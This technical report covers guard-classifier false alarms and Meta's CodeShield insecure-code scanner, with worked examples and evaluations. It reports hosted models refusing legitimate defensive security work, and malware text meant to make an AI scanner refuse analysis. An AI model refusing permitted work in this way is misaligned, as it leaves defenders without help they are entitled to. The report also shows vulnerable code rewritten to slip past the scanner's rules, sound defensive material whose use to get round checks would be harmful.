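Suppose a coding assistant receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious, and its filter has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. The filter catches 80 malicious requests and misses 20. It also stops 1% of the 99,900 harmless requests, or 999. Of its 1,079 alarms, 80 are right, which gives a precision of about 7%.

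In general, if *b* is the share of requests that are malicious, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate:

precision = *rb* ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

For half the alarms to be right at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08%.

The operator can lower the false alarm rate by raising the score at which the filter blocks, but the filter will then miss more attacks. The rates in this table are invented to show the effect.

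| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Attacks caught | Harmless requests stopped | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 3% | 90 | 2,997 | 3% |
| Medium | 80% | 1% | 80 | 999 | 7% |
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 60 | 100 | 38% |

The best row depends on what the system does after an alarm. If it only logs the request for review, staff spend time on 999 false alarms, but if it blocks the request, 999 users don't get an answer.

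In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) show how much the choice of threshold can affect false alarms. Jev is a model that returns a probability for a question the developer chooses, in this case whether a prompt is harmful. With a threshold of 0.5, it blocked 698 of 720 harmful prompts and 24 of 250 harmless ones that sounded dangerous. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed 23 of the 24 false alarms but let through 37 more harmful prompts. The prompts covered harm in general, and a classifier whose scores separate security requests less cleanly would miss more harmful requests for the same reduction in false alarms.

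A detector's precision also depends on how closely the harmless traffic resembles attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured one detector's precision when 2% of cases were attacks. Precision was 11.7% if all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks. A security company's harmless traffic is closer to the attack-like kind, so its staff would see more false alarms than users of a general assistant with the same filter.

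One way to reduce false alarms is to limit checks to high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which does a similar calculation for impersonation attacks, suggests this approach. For a coding agent, that might mean applying the strictest filter only before it runs code against an outside machine.

Very low false positive rates are also hard to verify. If a classifier flagged none of CyberSecEval's 750 harmless prompts, its true false positive rate on such prompts could still be as high as about 0.4%, using the standard 95% upper bound of 3 ÷ 750. At that rate and 80% recall, only one alarm in six would be correct in the example above. An operator needs thousands of harmless requests from the product's own traffic to measure the rate precisely.

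### What defenders reported in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation. Hugging Face's staff asked Claude Opus and Fable to analyse the attack commands and exploit code, but the models largely refused, according to TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026). The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines.

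The same article describes an exercise at the security company ExtraHop. Many models refused to help investigate an attack when the request named the vulnerability. Most of them completed the task when the team described the suspicious network behaviour instead, but one refused every version.

Bianco (2026) named this problem in *The safety penalty*. In *Sorry, I can't help with that*, written for Cisco's security research group, Talos, he argued that refusals can slow or halt an automated investigation while the attacker keeps working. He wants security teams to set their own guardrails and, with authorisation, temporarily lift particular ones. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* describes a use for unwanted interventions, which can point defenders to a flaw worth investigating.

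These accounts show that the problem occurs, but not how often. Some of the companies also sell products that switch between models, so they benefit from drawing attention to refusals. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *CyberDualEval*. They built 430 tasks from vulnerable software and made three requests about each: to find and explain a flaw, to write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration of the flaw), and to write an exploit. Security experts rated how much each proof of concept would help an attacker. The researchers counted all the explanations and the 157 least dangerous proofs of concept as safe.

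Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. Of all refusals by closed models, 99.5% came from the provider's filters or from an automatic switch to another model. The study is therefore more relevant to guard classifiers than most refusal tests are, although the providers' filters are not open.

The number of false alarms depends partly on which requests count as safe. GPT-6 Astra refused all 157 of the safer proofs of concept but only 5 of the 430 requests for an explanation, so it would have few false alarms if every proof of concept were counted as unsafe. Claude Opus 5.5 refused nearly half the requests for an explanation, which count as safe at every threshold in the study. Giving it a realistic reason for the request, such as a penetration test for a client, made it less likely to help with safe tasks, much as Campbell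 and colleagues found with older models.

Attackers can also try to exploit refusals. WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker*, an article from the security company ESET, describes malware containing text meant to make a language-model scanner refuse to analyse it. It is unknown whether this worked. If a file triggers a refusal, the scanning system should send it to a human reviewer and never treat it as clean.

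### What carries over to open classifiers

The 2026 reports are about hosted models, whose customers generally can't see or adjust the provider's filter. The three open-weight models in CyberDualEval each refused between 0 and 10 of 1,290 requests. A security team that runs one of them gets few refusals but also little protection, and can choose what filter to add.

Open guard classifiers and hosted filters can both misclassify defenders as attackers, but the operator of an open classifier has more ways to respond. One is to rewrite the cyber part of Llama Guard's S2 category. This may not work reliably, because although Meta invites users to edit the categories, *TRACE* lists every Llama Guard model it tested as not supporting user-defined ones. An operator should therefore run the same harmless and malicious security requests under the old and new wording and compare the verdicts.

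The operator can also vary its checks by user. For security staff whose identity it has confirmed, a company might check only the answers, while checking both requests and answers for everyone else. That would make the staff accounts more valuable to steal, so the company would still want to log their requests.

A compromise is to block only the highest-scoring requests at the input and check the answers to uncertain ones. Cognetti and Krishnamachari tried this with Jev, which had to check the answers to only 79 of 970 prompts. It stopped 7 answers to harmful prompts but also wrongly stopped 6 to harmless ones. Jev saw those answers without the requests. Llama Guard normally reads both, which might help it do better, but an operator would have to test that on real security work.

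## How CodeShield detects insecure code

CodeShield checks generated code against fixed rules for risky programming practices, such as hashing a password with MD5. It doesn't consider the user's request, so a security engineer's wording can't trigger it, as it can a guard classifier. Most answers get only a fast check, and suspicious ones also get a slower one. Each rule matches a flaw only in the forms its author expected. One user found that CodeShield missed SQL injection even though Meta had written a rule for it.

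### Rules from a benchmark

CodeShield's rules come from the Insecure Code Detector (ICD), which Bhatt and colleagues built for CyberSecEval. In 2023 the ICD had 189 rules for 50 CWEs in eight languages: C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Rust. The researchers aimed to cover the ten most relevant patterns in each language, so rarer weaknesses may well have no rule.

Some rules are regular expressions, which match sequences of characters. Others match the structure of the code, using Semgrep or weggli, a similar tool for C and C++ only. Rust is not among the seven languages Bhatt and colleagues list for their Semgrep rules, so the Rust rules must all be regular expressions.

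*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) illustrates the three kinds of rule with the risky C function `strcpy()`. The regular expression is:

`strcpy\([^,]+,\s*[^)]+\)`

The regular expression matches the word `strcpy` and an opening bracket, then any text up to a comma, then any text up to a closing bracket. It matches the call `strcpy(name, input)`, but also a comment that warns programmers never to write that call. It misses the call if there is a space before the bracket. Semgrep avoids both mistakes because it separates code from comments and ignores spacing. But regular expressions are fast and work on any text, including code too broken to run.

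#### How the rules became tests

Bhatt and colleagues ran the ICD over a large collection of open-source code and built tests from the matches. An autocomplete test gives a model the ten lines before the risky one and asks it to continue. An instruct test gives it a written request, which another language model composed from the risky line and the code around it. The ICD then scans the answer, and the model passes if no rule matches:

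pass rate = answers with no match ÷ all tests

Clare (2024), in *Purple Teaming your LLM with Purple Llama*, shows an autocomplete test whose prompt stops just after the program opens a file called `weights.p`. The natural next line, which the original program uses, calls `pickle.load`, a Python function that restores saved objects. A pickle file can run commands when a program loads it, so loading one from an untrusted source is dangerous. The matching instruct test asks for a function that receives a dictionary of weights and saves the updated model. That request doesn't require loading a pickle file, so a model can pass without having to avoid `pickle.load`.

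Some prompts also made models more likely to write insecure code. Hariharan (2024) found that many of the autocomplete samples contained comments mentioning insecure practices, and that removing the comments raised models' scores by 12.2% to 22.2%.

A model that writes nonsense will usually pass a check for insecure code, since nonsense rarely contains an insecure call. Bhatt and colleagues therefore also scored each answer with BLEU, which measures how closely one text resembles another. They compared each answer with the original code, which contains the flaw, so a model that reproduces the flaw scores higher on quality and lower on security. This may explain part of the finding that better coding models write more insecure code. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because Wan and colleagues later saw insecure code increase with model size, a comparison that does not involve BLEU.

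Because the benchmark uses one set of rules to write and grade its tests, a model passes if it avoids `strcpy()` but introduces a flaw that no rule describes. The benchmark is also a poor test of CodeShield, because CodeShield uses the same rules and so will catch most of what the benchmark counts as insecure.

#### Broken code and risky habits

Language models often produce fragments, such as a single function without its imports, or code with a syntax error. Bhatt and colleagues designed the ICD to handle both. A sample function in Meta's *CodeShield Scanner Tutorial* has an extra closing bracket, apparently by accident, so Python would refuse to run it, but CodeShield still flags its use of MD5. Many analysers need valid code. For example, Bandit, a Python scanner, starts by building a syntax tree, according to *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), and Python's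 parser can't build one from code with a stray bracket.

The ICD also targets insecure practices, rather than trying to prove that an attacker could exploit them, because it works on fragments of code. The danger of `pickle.load` in Clare's example depends on who can change `weights.p`. If only the program writes that file, the call may be harmless, but the ICD can't determine that from ten lines of code. Meta says CodeShield is partly meant to improve "code hygiene", which means discouraging risky habits even where they do no immediate harm. Operators can therefore expect some alerts about safe code, such as a program that uses MD5 to find duplicate photos rather than to protect passwords.

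The researchers checked the ICD by hand on 50 answers per language and found a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%.

### One scan from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant for a login function, and the assistant writes this one in Python:

```python
import hashlib

def log_in(cursor, username, password):
    digest = hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()
    cursor.execute("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + username
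                   + "' AND password_hash = '" + digest + "'")
    return cursor.fetchone()
```

The function has two serious flaws. It hashes passwords with MD5, which is so fast that a thief who steals the stored hashes can try billions of passwords against them. It also inserts the username directly into the database query. In many databases, a visitor who enters `admin'--` turns the rest of the query, including the password check, into a comment and logs in as the administrator.

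#### Finding the code and its language

The assistant's answer will probably contain explanation as well as the function. Chat models usually put code between markers, and the opening marker often names the language. The language matters because each Semgrep rule applies only to the languages it lists. CodeShield doesn't always need this label, since it flagged an unlabelled MD5 function in one user's test.

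Meta's documents differ on how many languages CodeShield covers. The package's README and Wan and colleagues give seven, while the 2023 paper and Meta's current documentation give eight. Counting C and C++ as one language would explain the difference, but Meta doesn't say whether it did this.

#### The fast layer and the slow layer

CodeShield first runs a quick scan for suspicious patterns. If it finds none, the scan ends there. If it finds one, the code goes to a slower and more thorough analysis. Meta has published three sets of figures for this process:

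| Account | Scans that end at the fast layer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's package README, April 2024 | Over 98% | About 99% of requests within 70 ms; 90% of the rest within 450 ms |
| Wan and colleagues, July 2024 | 90% | Fast layer within 60 ms; slow layer about 300 ms |
| Meta's current documentation | About 90% | Fast layer under 100 ms; slow layer about 300 ms on average |

The slow layer would therefore examine about 100 of every 1,000 answers by the newer figures, but fewer than 20 by the README's. Meta doesn't explain the gap. Traffic with more code would probably trigger the slow layer more often, so an operator of a coding assistant should plan for the higher figure. Even at that rate, the delay is small compared with the several seconds a model may take to write a long program.

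The design saves time but loses some recall, because the slow layer checks only the programs that the fast layer flags. For example, if the fast layer flags 85 of 100 insecure programs, CodeShield can catch at most 85, however good the slow layer is.

#### The result

Each finding has a description, a CWE number, a line number and a severity. In Meta's tutorial, one call to MD5 produces three findings, two under CWE-327 (use of a broken or risky cryptographic algorithm) and one under CWE-328 (use of a weak hash), so the number of findings is a poor measure of the number of flaws. The tutorial's output puts the call on line 7, which is correct only when counting from the top of the message, including the sentence before the code. The call is on line 5 of the code itself, so a tool that highlights the flaw in a developer's editor would have to correct for the difference.

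The operator's software can ignore the findings, show the developer a warning, or block the answer. Meta's README suggests warning or blocking, depending on the product. A warning suits an editor, where a developer can judge whether using MD5 is a problem in that program. Blocking makes more sense if an agent will run the code without anyone reading it. The severity label does not determine the treatment. In the tutorial, all three findings have the severity "warning", but LlamaFirewall, the framework that now includes CodeShield, blocks the message.

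### The same flaws in a different form

The two rules below are simplified versions written for the login function, and Meta's own rules may cover more cases. A regular expression is enough for the hash:

`hashlib\.md5\(`

The query needs a Semgrep rule, because the code spreads it over two lines and could name the variables anything:

```yaml
rules:
  - id: sql-built-from-strings
    languages: [python]
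    severity: WARNING
    message: SQL query built by joining strings (CWE-89)
    pattern: $CURSOR.execute($LEFT + $RIGHT, ...)
```

Names that begin with a dollar sign stand for any expression, and the three dots stand for any further arguments. The rule therefore matches every call to `execute` whose first argument joins two expressions with a plus sign. It matches the call in the login function, where one of those expressions comes from the visitor. It would also match a harmless call whose long query a programmer had split into two fixed strings for readability.

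This version of the function has both flaws but matches neither rule:

```python
import hashlib

def log_in(cursor, username, password):
    digest = hashlib.new("md5", password.encode()).hexdigest()
    query = f"SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '{username}' AND password_hash = '{digest}'"
    cursor.execute(query)
    return cursor.fetchone()
```

`hashlib.new("md5", ...)` computes the same hash through a different function. The query is also the same, but the code now builds it with an f-string, Python's notation for placing variables inside text, instead of a plus sign, and passes it to `execute` as the variable `query`. Code like this need not be an attempt to hide anything, since f-strings are common in modern Python and a model could easily produce either version for the same request.

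Rule writers can add the missing forms. Bandit's *B608*, a rule for the same flaw, looks for SQL-like strings that the program builds with a plus sign, an f-string or one of Python's older formatting methods. It reports low confidence for such a string alone and medium confidence if the string goes into a call such as `execute`. This should catch the rewritten query, but a broader rule also flags more harmless code, such as an error message that reads like a query.

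A change can also satisfy a rule without making the code safe. Replacing MD5 with SHA-256 would silence the hash rule, but SHA-256 is fast too, so it is still a bad choice for passwords. A proper fix uses a deliberately slow function designed for passwords, such as Argon2, and sends the username to the database separately:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT id, password_hash FROM users WHERE name = %s", (username,))
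```

The function would then check the password against the stored hash with Argon2's own verification function.

### A rule that did not fire

Meta's repository contains a Semgrep rule for SQL injection in Python, `sql_injection_cursor_execute.yaml`, along with examples of code it should catch. GitHub user njmennona reported in *Issues with testing env(input) and Pythonic SQLi [CodeShield]*, issue 91 on the project's GitHub page, that the rule worked when Semgrep ran it directly, but that CodeShield found nothing in the same examples.

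The user then tried the project's own tests. CodeShield flagged an MD5 function but marked `eval(input)` as safe, even though `eval` runs whatever text it receives as Python code. Under Meta's test, CodeShield should flag that call, so the miss seems more likely to be a fault than a deliberate omission.

The two-layer design could explain the result. If the fast layer has no pattern for SQL injection, a program whose only flaw is an injectable query will never reach the slow layer, where the Semgrep rule may be. In that case, CodeShield might catch both flaws in the original login function, because MD5 would send the whole program to the slow layer. A developer who fixed only the hash could then find that the SQL warning disappeared too, even though the query was unchanged. But CodeShield might also have failed to recognise the examples as Python, or failed to start Semgrep on that user's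 computer. Scanning the login function with and without the MD5 line would help distinguish these explanations.

A rule may therefore not run by default even if its file exists. Meta's overview gives the number of weaknesses covered but doesn't list the rules active in a standard installation. Before relying on CodeShield, an operator should test it with one known bad example of each weakness that matters, scanning each separately so that one flaw can't trigger the analysis that reveals another.

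### What the rules cannot express

#### A missing permission check

This function deletes an invoice:

```python
def delete_invoice(cursor, invoice_id):
    cursor.execute("DELETE FROM invoices WHERE id = %s", (invoice_id,))
```

The function sends the invoice number to the database safely, so it has no SQL injection vulnerability. But it never checks whether the user owns the invoice. If no other part of the program does, any customer can delete another customer's records. A general rule can't specify what the missing check should look like or whether it belongs in this function.

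A rule written for one project can do better. *Fine-tuning Semgrep for Ruby Security* (s0rcy, 2024) contains two rules for Ruby on Rails web applications. The first detects SQL injection and works on most Rails applications without changes. The second checks that code uses Pundit, a library for permission checks. s0rcy calls it a "rule template" because each team has to adapt it to its own code. CodeShield gives every operator the same rules, so it can supply checks like the first, but checks like the second would require extra work.

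#### Data that crosses files

In a Java example from Sonar, a company that sells code analysis software, one file receives a name from a web request, a second passes it on, and a third joins it to a database query. A simple rule could flag the third file for joining text to a query, but it could not determine whether the name came from a web request or a fixed list, because that information is in the first file.

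More powerful analysers track how data moves through a program. GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources*, a rule for its CodeQL analyser, looks for user input that reaches a database query. CodeQL stores the code in a database and can trace values from one function to another. Semgrep also has a mode for tracking data, called taint tracking. An example rule in *semgrep rule creator*, a guide from the security company Trail of Bits, specifies `request.args.get(...)` as a source of untrusted data and `eval(...)` as a dangerous destination. The rule flags `eval` when it receives data from that source and ignores `eval("print('safe')")`, whereas a rule that matched every call to `eval` would flag both.

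Taint tracking is less useful for code fragments. In the login function, `username` is only a parameter, and nothing in the code shows that it comes from a web request. A rule that looks for `request.args.get(...)` as the source would therefore miss the flaw. A cruder rule that flags every query built by joining strings can catch more real flaws in fragments, but it also raises more false alarms. Taint tracking becomes more useful when the filter has access to the whole project.

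#### Unsafe configuration

Much of a system's security depends on settings outside the program. A secure login page offers little protection if a configuration file leaves the database open to the internet. Semgrep can check such files. One rule in Trail of Bits' *30 new Semgrep rules* (2024) flags services open on every network interface in Docker Compose, a format for describing which services run together. Others flag software downloads over unencrypted connections.

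CodeShield's coverage is limited because Meta's list of languages includes only general programming languages. The existing system could include rules for settings in Python code, such as one that turns on a web application's debug mode. It does not cover Docker Compose files or shell scripts, although coding assistants often write both.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their tests concentrate on obviously insecure practices and leave out subtle bugs that depend on a program's logic. They recommend analyzing the code further before it ships, both statically and dynamically (by observing the program while it runs).

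### Adding rules and keeping them current

Anyone can copy and change the ICD's rules under their MIT licence. Trail of Bits recommends writing a test file for each Semgrep rule and keeping it beside the rule. Comments in the test file mark which lines the rule should flag and which it should ignore, and Semgrep can automatically check the rule against them. A useful test file for the login function would mark the f-string version to be flagged and the placeholder version to be ignored.

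Issue 91 shows that a rule can work in Semgrep but not in CodeShield. Whoever writes a rule therefore needs to test it in both, and may have to add a pattern to the fast layer before the rule works in CodeShield.

LlamaFirewall offers an easier option for simple cases. Meta's documentation describes custom scanners that run beside CodeShield and use either a regular expression or a language model prompt. For example, a company could use a regular expression to block any answer that contains an access key in its own format, in any programming language. Regular expressions only match text, so they are poorly suited to finding flaws that depend on the structure of the code.

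Meta seems to have done little to maintain the CodeShield package. It released version 1.0.0 on 18 April 2024 and version 1.0.1 the next day, and had released nothing newer by September 2026. Chennabasappa and colleagues' LlamaFirewall installs that same package, so choosing the newer framework does not bring newer rules. LlamaFirewall's latest release, 1.0.3, dates from 29 May 2025, according to PyPI (2025), Python's package index. It still had about 6,000 downloads a month in spring 2026, although automated systems often account for many such downloads.

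The source code may be ahead of the packages. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, recorded changes to Meta's repository in February 2025, but that repository also holds Llama Guard and the benchmarks, so the changes may not have involved CodeShield. Semgrep is under active development, and Semgrep (2026) lists a new version on 13 May 2026 and support for more than 30 languages, but a newer engine does not add rules to the ICD.

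Rules written in 2024 are still useful for detecting long-standing mistakes, such as hashing passwords with MD5 or leaving code open to SQL injection. The gaps will be in coverage of libraries and programming styles that have become popular since then. An operator who depends on CodeShield should therefore treat its rules as a starting point and take responsibility for updating them.

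## Tests of CodeShield on generated code

In 2023 Meta checked the rules behind CodeShield by hand and found a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%. Meta does not appear to have measured either again. Outside researchers have since tested CodeShield in at least three studies, with very different results. It blocked 68% of the bad programs in one study, and in another it caught most command injection flaws but no cross-site scripting. Much of the variation probably comes from differences in the mix of weaknesses in the code, since CodeShield has rules for only some weaknesses.

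### Meta's check by hand

Bhatt and colleagues labelled 50 model answers in each of eight languages as secure or insecure, then compared their labels with the ICD's results. They wanted to know whether the ICD could grade a benchmark, and judged it good enough to show how prone a model is to writing insecure code across hundreds of tests. A fair number of misses is acceptable in a benchmark if they affect every model about equally, but not in a filter, where each missed flaw may end up in a real program.

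The paper gives percentages but not the counts behind them. The ICD flagged 30% of answers across the whole benchmark. If the 400 labelled answers were typical, the counts would be roughly these:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | 115 | 31 | 146 |
| Secure | 5 | 249 | 254 |
| Total | 120 | 280 | 400 |

On these numbers, about 36% of the answers were insecure, so the benchmark's figure of 30% was somewhat too low. The false positive rate would be about 2%. The sample puts overall recall between about 72% and 85%, but each language would have only about 18 insecure answers. With so few, a measured recall of 78% in one language would be compatible with a true value from 52% to 94%, so the differences between languages in Meta's results may be largely due to chance.

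The main problem is that the test prompts came from code the ICD had already flagged, which a larger sample would not fix. For example, a model that continues the lines before a call to `strcpy()` has few chances to leave out a permission check. Labelling by hand removes part of the circularity, since a person can mark an answer insecure even if no rule matches it. But the prompts still steer the models towards weaknesses that the rules cover, so recall on other code could well be lower than 79%.

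The check was also done four months before Meta released CodeShield and covered only the ICD, so the recall figure does not account for any flaws that CodeShield's fast layer misses.

#### One measurement, many citations

Later publications have repeated the 96% and 79% figures, but not always with the details of the test. In July 2024 Wan and colleagues gave them with almost the same description of the method, and warned that CodeShield "is not a panacea". Chennabasappa and colleagues gave them again in 2025 and linked them to CyberSecEval 3, the 2024 benchmark, which makes them look newer than they are. By June 2026 the blog post *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026) was citing them as results on "a labelled dataset of insecure code completions", without mentioning the year of the test or how Meta chose the prompts. Meta's CodeShield documentation now gives the filter's speed and coverage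 but no accuracy figure.

The figures in these documents all seem to come from one measurement, made on answers from 2023 models, though readers may mistake them for several measurements that agree.

### LLM-CSEC and the three CWEs

In *LLM-CSEC*, Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025) ran CodeShield and two other static analysers, GitHub's CodeQL and the commercial Snyk Code, on C and C++ code. They used MITRE's lists of weaknesses in C and C++ to write 84 prompts, each meant to give a model the chance to make a particular mistake. For CWE-14, for example, they requested a program that stores a password in memory and clears it after use. The obvious way to clear it can fail because a compiler may remove that step as unnecessary.

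Ten models answered every prompt twice, first with only "You are a helpful assistant." as the system prompt, then with a system prompt that described the assistant as good at writing secure code. Eight were open models with 3 to 22 billion parameters, and the other two were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All ten are now old. The totals below add up the paper's results for each model.

| Tool | Distinct CWEs, plain prompt | Distinct CWEs, security prompt | Files flagged, plain prompt | Files flagged, security prompt |
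|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 37 | 29 | 187 of 836 (22%) | 181 of 810 (22%) |
| Snyk Code | 10 | 12 | No usable figure | No usable figure |
| CodeShield | 3 | 2 | 36 of 836 (4%) | 43 of 810 (5%) |

(The paper's file counts for Snyk Code repeat CodeQL's exactly, which is almost certainly a copying mistake.)

CodeShield had 23 rules for C and C++ and Snyk Code had 31, so the number of rules explains only part of the gap between them. The three CWEs that CodeShield reported were two kinds of memory error and CWE-242, the use of a function that is never safe to call. Neither of the other tools reported CWE-242.

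#### Why three out of 37 is not a recall

These counts are of distinct CWEs, or kinds of flaw, so the ratio of 3 to 37 (8%) is not CodeShield's recall, which is the share of flaws it catches. For example, in a set of 109 insecure programs, 100 might misuse `strcpy()` while the other nine each contain a different rare flaw. A tool that catches only the `strcpy()` programs would report one CWE and have a recall of 92%, whereas catching one program of each kind would produce reports of ten CWEs but a recall of only 9%.

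In the study, CodeShield reported fewer distinct CWEs under the security prompt but flagged more files.

CodeQL's count is also inflated, because it often gives one flaw several CWE numbers. Four CWE numbers for unsafe file paths have identical counts for every model. The same is nearly true of CWE-252 and CWE-253, which both cover failing to check properly whether a function call worked. These two are by far the most common findings, with about 240 each under the plain prompt. Ignoring a failed call is bad practice, but often harmless in a short example program.

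The tools' counts are closer for memory errors. CodeQL reported 59 cases of copying data without checking its size (CWE-120) in the plain-prompt code. CodeShield's table lists 64 findings under CWE-119 and CWE-120, but for all 20 sets of code its findings add up to exactly twice the number of flagged files, so each finding was probably counted twice and the real number is probably about 32. It is unknown whether CodeQL's 59 cases include those 32.

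Nobody labelled the files by hand, so neither tool's alerts can serve as ground truth. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) notes that CodeQL can miss vulnerabilities in generated code and that relying on a single scanner is not enough. According to *PurpCode*, CodeQL also raises false alarms for the vulnerabilities it reports most often in such code. Shahid and colleagues said they used three tools to get a fuller view of the code, not to rank the tools.

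#### Code that does not compile

CodeQL has to compile a C or C++ program before analysing it. Some of the generated files had syntax errors and others used unsupported libraries, so CodeQL never examined them. The 836 files in the table include these, so CodeQL flagged more than 22% of the files it could analyse.

CodeShield doesn't need to compile code, which is an advantage for a filter because a file that fails to compile on one machine may compile on another, and a developer who adds a missing library usually leaves the flaw in place. CodeShield could therefore read more of the files, but it flagged far fewer.

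Shahid and colleagues' prompts were harder for CodeShield than Meta's because they gave nearly every weakness on MITRE's lists about the same weight, including obscure ones that Meta did not try to cover. Everyday code probably falls between the two sets of prompts.

### STELP's comparison

Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *STELP*, measured how often CodeShield blocks code that is dangerous to run. They work at the bank Capital One, and their paper introduces a rival tool, also called STELP. The tool checks generated Python code against a list of permitted operations and then runs it under restrictions.

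The InjectedHumanEval benchmark is based on HumanEval, a public set of 164 short Python exercises with solutions. Llama 3.3 70B rewrote the solutions, inserting one of 12 weaknesses each time, and people removed the rewrites that had gone wrong. The benchmark contains the 164 original solutions, which count as safe, and 470 unsafe ones.

CodeShield blocked 68% of the unsafe programs and allowed 93% of the safe ones. STELP blocked all the unsafe programs and allowed 98.1% of the safe ones.

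#### What the unsafe programs contain

Some of the injected weaknesses are ones that any security scanner should look for, such as running a user's text as code or loading an untrusted pickle file. In 201 of the 470 programs, though, the weakness is that the program hangs or wastes resources, for example through an endless loop or a file that it never closes. Another 34 programs write past the end of a list, which can corrupt memory in C but in Python normally just causes an error. An agent that runs code automatically needs protection from endless loops, but Meta designed the ICD to find insecure coding practices, and a low score on endless loops is weak evidence that it does that badly.

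The 68% is hard to interpret. According to a table in the paper's appendix, CodeShield supports only two of the 12 injected weaknesses, and those two account for 80 programs, or 17% of the unsafe set. But CodeShield blocked about 320 programs, so at least 240 of them contained a weakness that it supposedly doesn't cover.

The most likely explanation is that many programs matched a rule for some other reason. Two other weaknesses in the benchmark have examples that call `exec`, which runs text as code, and a rule for code injection might well catch those calls. Shinde and colleagues also told Llama to make the injected code strong enough to disrupt the system, so the model may have added risky calls to programs meant to show a different weakness. They don't break down CodeShield's blocks by weakness, so the 68% doesn't show how often CodeShield recognised the flaw they had injected.

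The same appendix table lists `eval(user_input)` and a SQL injection example as code CodeShield can detect, but the GitHub user who opened issue 91 found that it missed both kinds of flaw. The difference could come from that user's installation, or the table could describe CodeShield's rules rather than results from running them.

#### An uneven contest

The researchers configured STELP with the fewest permissions that would let the safe test programs run, tuned the configuration slightly, and then scored it on those same programs. Its score of 98.1% therefore doesn't measure how much ordinary code STELP would allow. The configuration permits eight standard Python libraries, such as those for mathematics and text, and a short list of built-in functions. It would probably block both the vulnerable and corrected versions of the customer search from earlier sections, since both need to call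 a database.

STELP's list of allowed functions is so strict that most insertions fail automatically. STELP stopped 311 of the 470 unsafe programs because they called a function that was not on the list. In about 30 other cases, it recorded errors that ordinary Python might also have raised, such as a wrong data type or a division by zero.

CodeShield's false positive rate of 7%, or about 11 of 164 programs, may be the more useful result. It is more than three times the 2% or so implied by Meta's check, even though the programs are simple exercises with no network or database access. Some of these alerts could be reasonable, though, since one HumanEval exercise involves computing the MD5 hash of a string, the kind of call that CodeShield warns about.

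### Results for single weaknesses

In the other direct test, reported in *Poison with Style* (2026), CodeShield flagged about 74% of vulnerable Python programs with operating system command injection (CWE-78). It flagged none of those with improper input validation (CWE-20), unsafe file paths (CWE-22) or cross-site scripting (CWE-79), the top weakness on MITRE's 2025 list. One model wrote all the programs, so the exact rates may not hold for code from other models.

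| Test | Code scanned | CodeShield's result | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatt and colleagues, 2023 | 400 answers in eight languages, to prompts built from ICD matches | Precision 96%, recall 79% | Accuracy of the ICD's rules on weaknesses close to those they cover |
| Shahid and colleagues, 2025 | 836 C and C++ files written under a plain prompt | 36 files flagged, 3 distinct CWEs | How often and how widely it raises alerts, with no check of whether they are right |
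| Shinde and colleagues, 2026 | 470 Python programs with an injected weakness and 164 without | 68% of unsafe and 7% of safe programs blocked | Blocking of code that is dangerous to run |
| *Poison with Style*, 2026 | Vulnerable Python programs with one of four weaknesses | 74% flagged for CWE-78, none for the other three | Recall for each weakness |
| GitHub issue 91 | Meta's own SQL injection examples and a call to `eval` | Both missed | Whether particular rules run in one installation |

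These results can all be correct at once, because overall recall is an average over weaknesses. If *w* is the share of all flaws that belong to one weakness and *r* is the filter's recall on that weakness:

overall recall = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

In a project whose flaws are all of the four kinds in *Poison with Style*, CodeShield's overall recall is 0.5 × 74%, or 37%, if half the flaws are command injection, and about 7% if only a tenth are. An operator who knows which weaknesses are most common in the company's own code can therefore learn more from recall figures for those weaknesses than from the 79%.

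Precision also changes, because it depends on how much of the code is insecure. Newer models seem to write insecure code less often on Meta's tests than 2023 models did. In *PurpCode*, CodeQL flagged 0.7% to 6.1% of the answers that four 2025 models gave to CyberSecEval's written requests, although CodeQL is a different tool from the ICD and misses some flaws. If 3% of answers are insecure, the recall and false positive rate from Meta's check give a precision of about 56%, compared with the published 96%. The rates from InjectedHumanEval give about 23%. If operators blocked code on every alert, a good share of those blocks would probably be mistakes, even if Meta's figures were accurate for the code it tested.

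Researchers have tested other analysers more convincingly, but no comparable test of CodeShield seems to exist. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compares reports from CodeQL and Semgrep with a manual review of 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* checks Semgrep's alerts against working exploits. CodeShield uses Semgrep for some of its rules, but Meta selected the rules and put a fast layer in front, so its accuracy could be quite different.

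## What static analysis misses, and what happens when its alerts are fed back

In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues tested how well static analysers work on generated code. On one benchmark, Semgrep and Bandit flagged about 5% of the insecure programs. On another, they flagged at least 80% of the insecure programs but also most of the secure ones. The researchers also fed the alerts back to the models writing the code. At best, this raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. At worst, models broke working programs to satisfy a rule. The study did not include CodeShield, which has its own rules but also relies partly on Semgrep and faces the same basic limits.

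### The same analysers on three benchmarks

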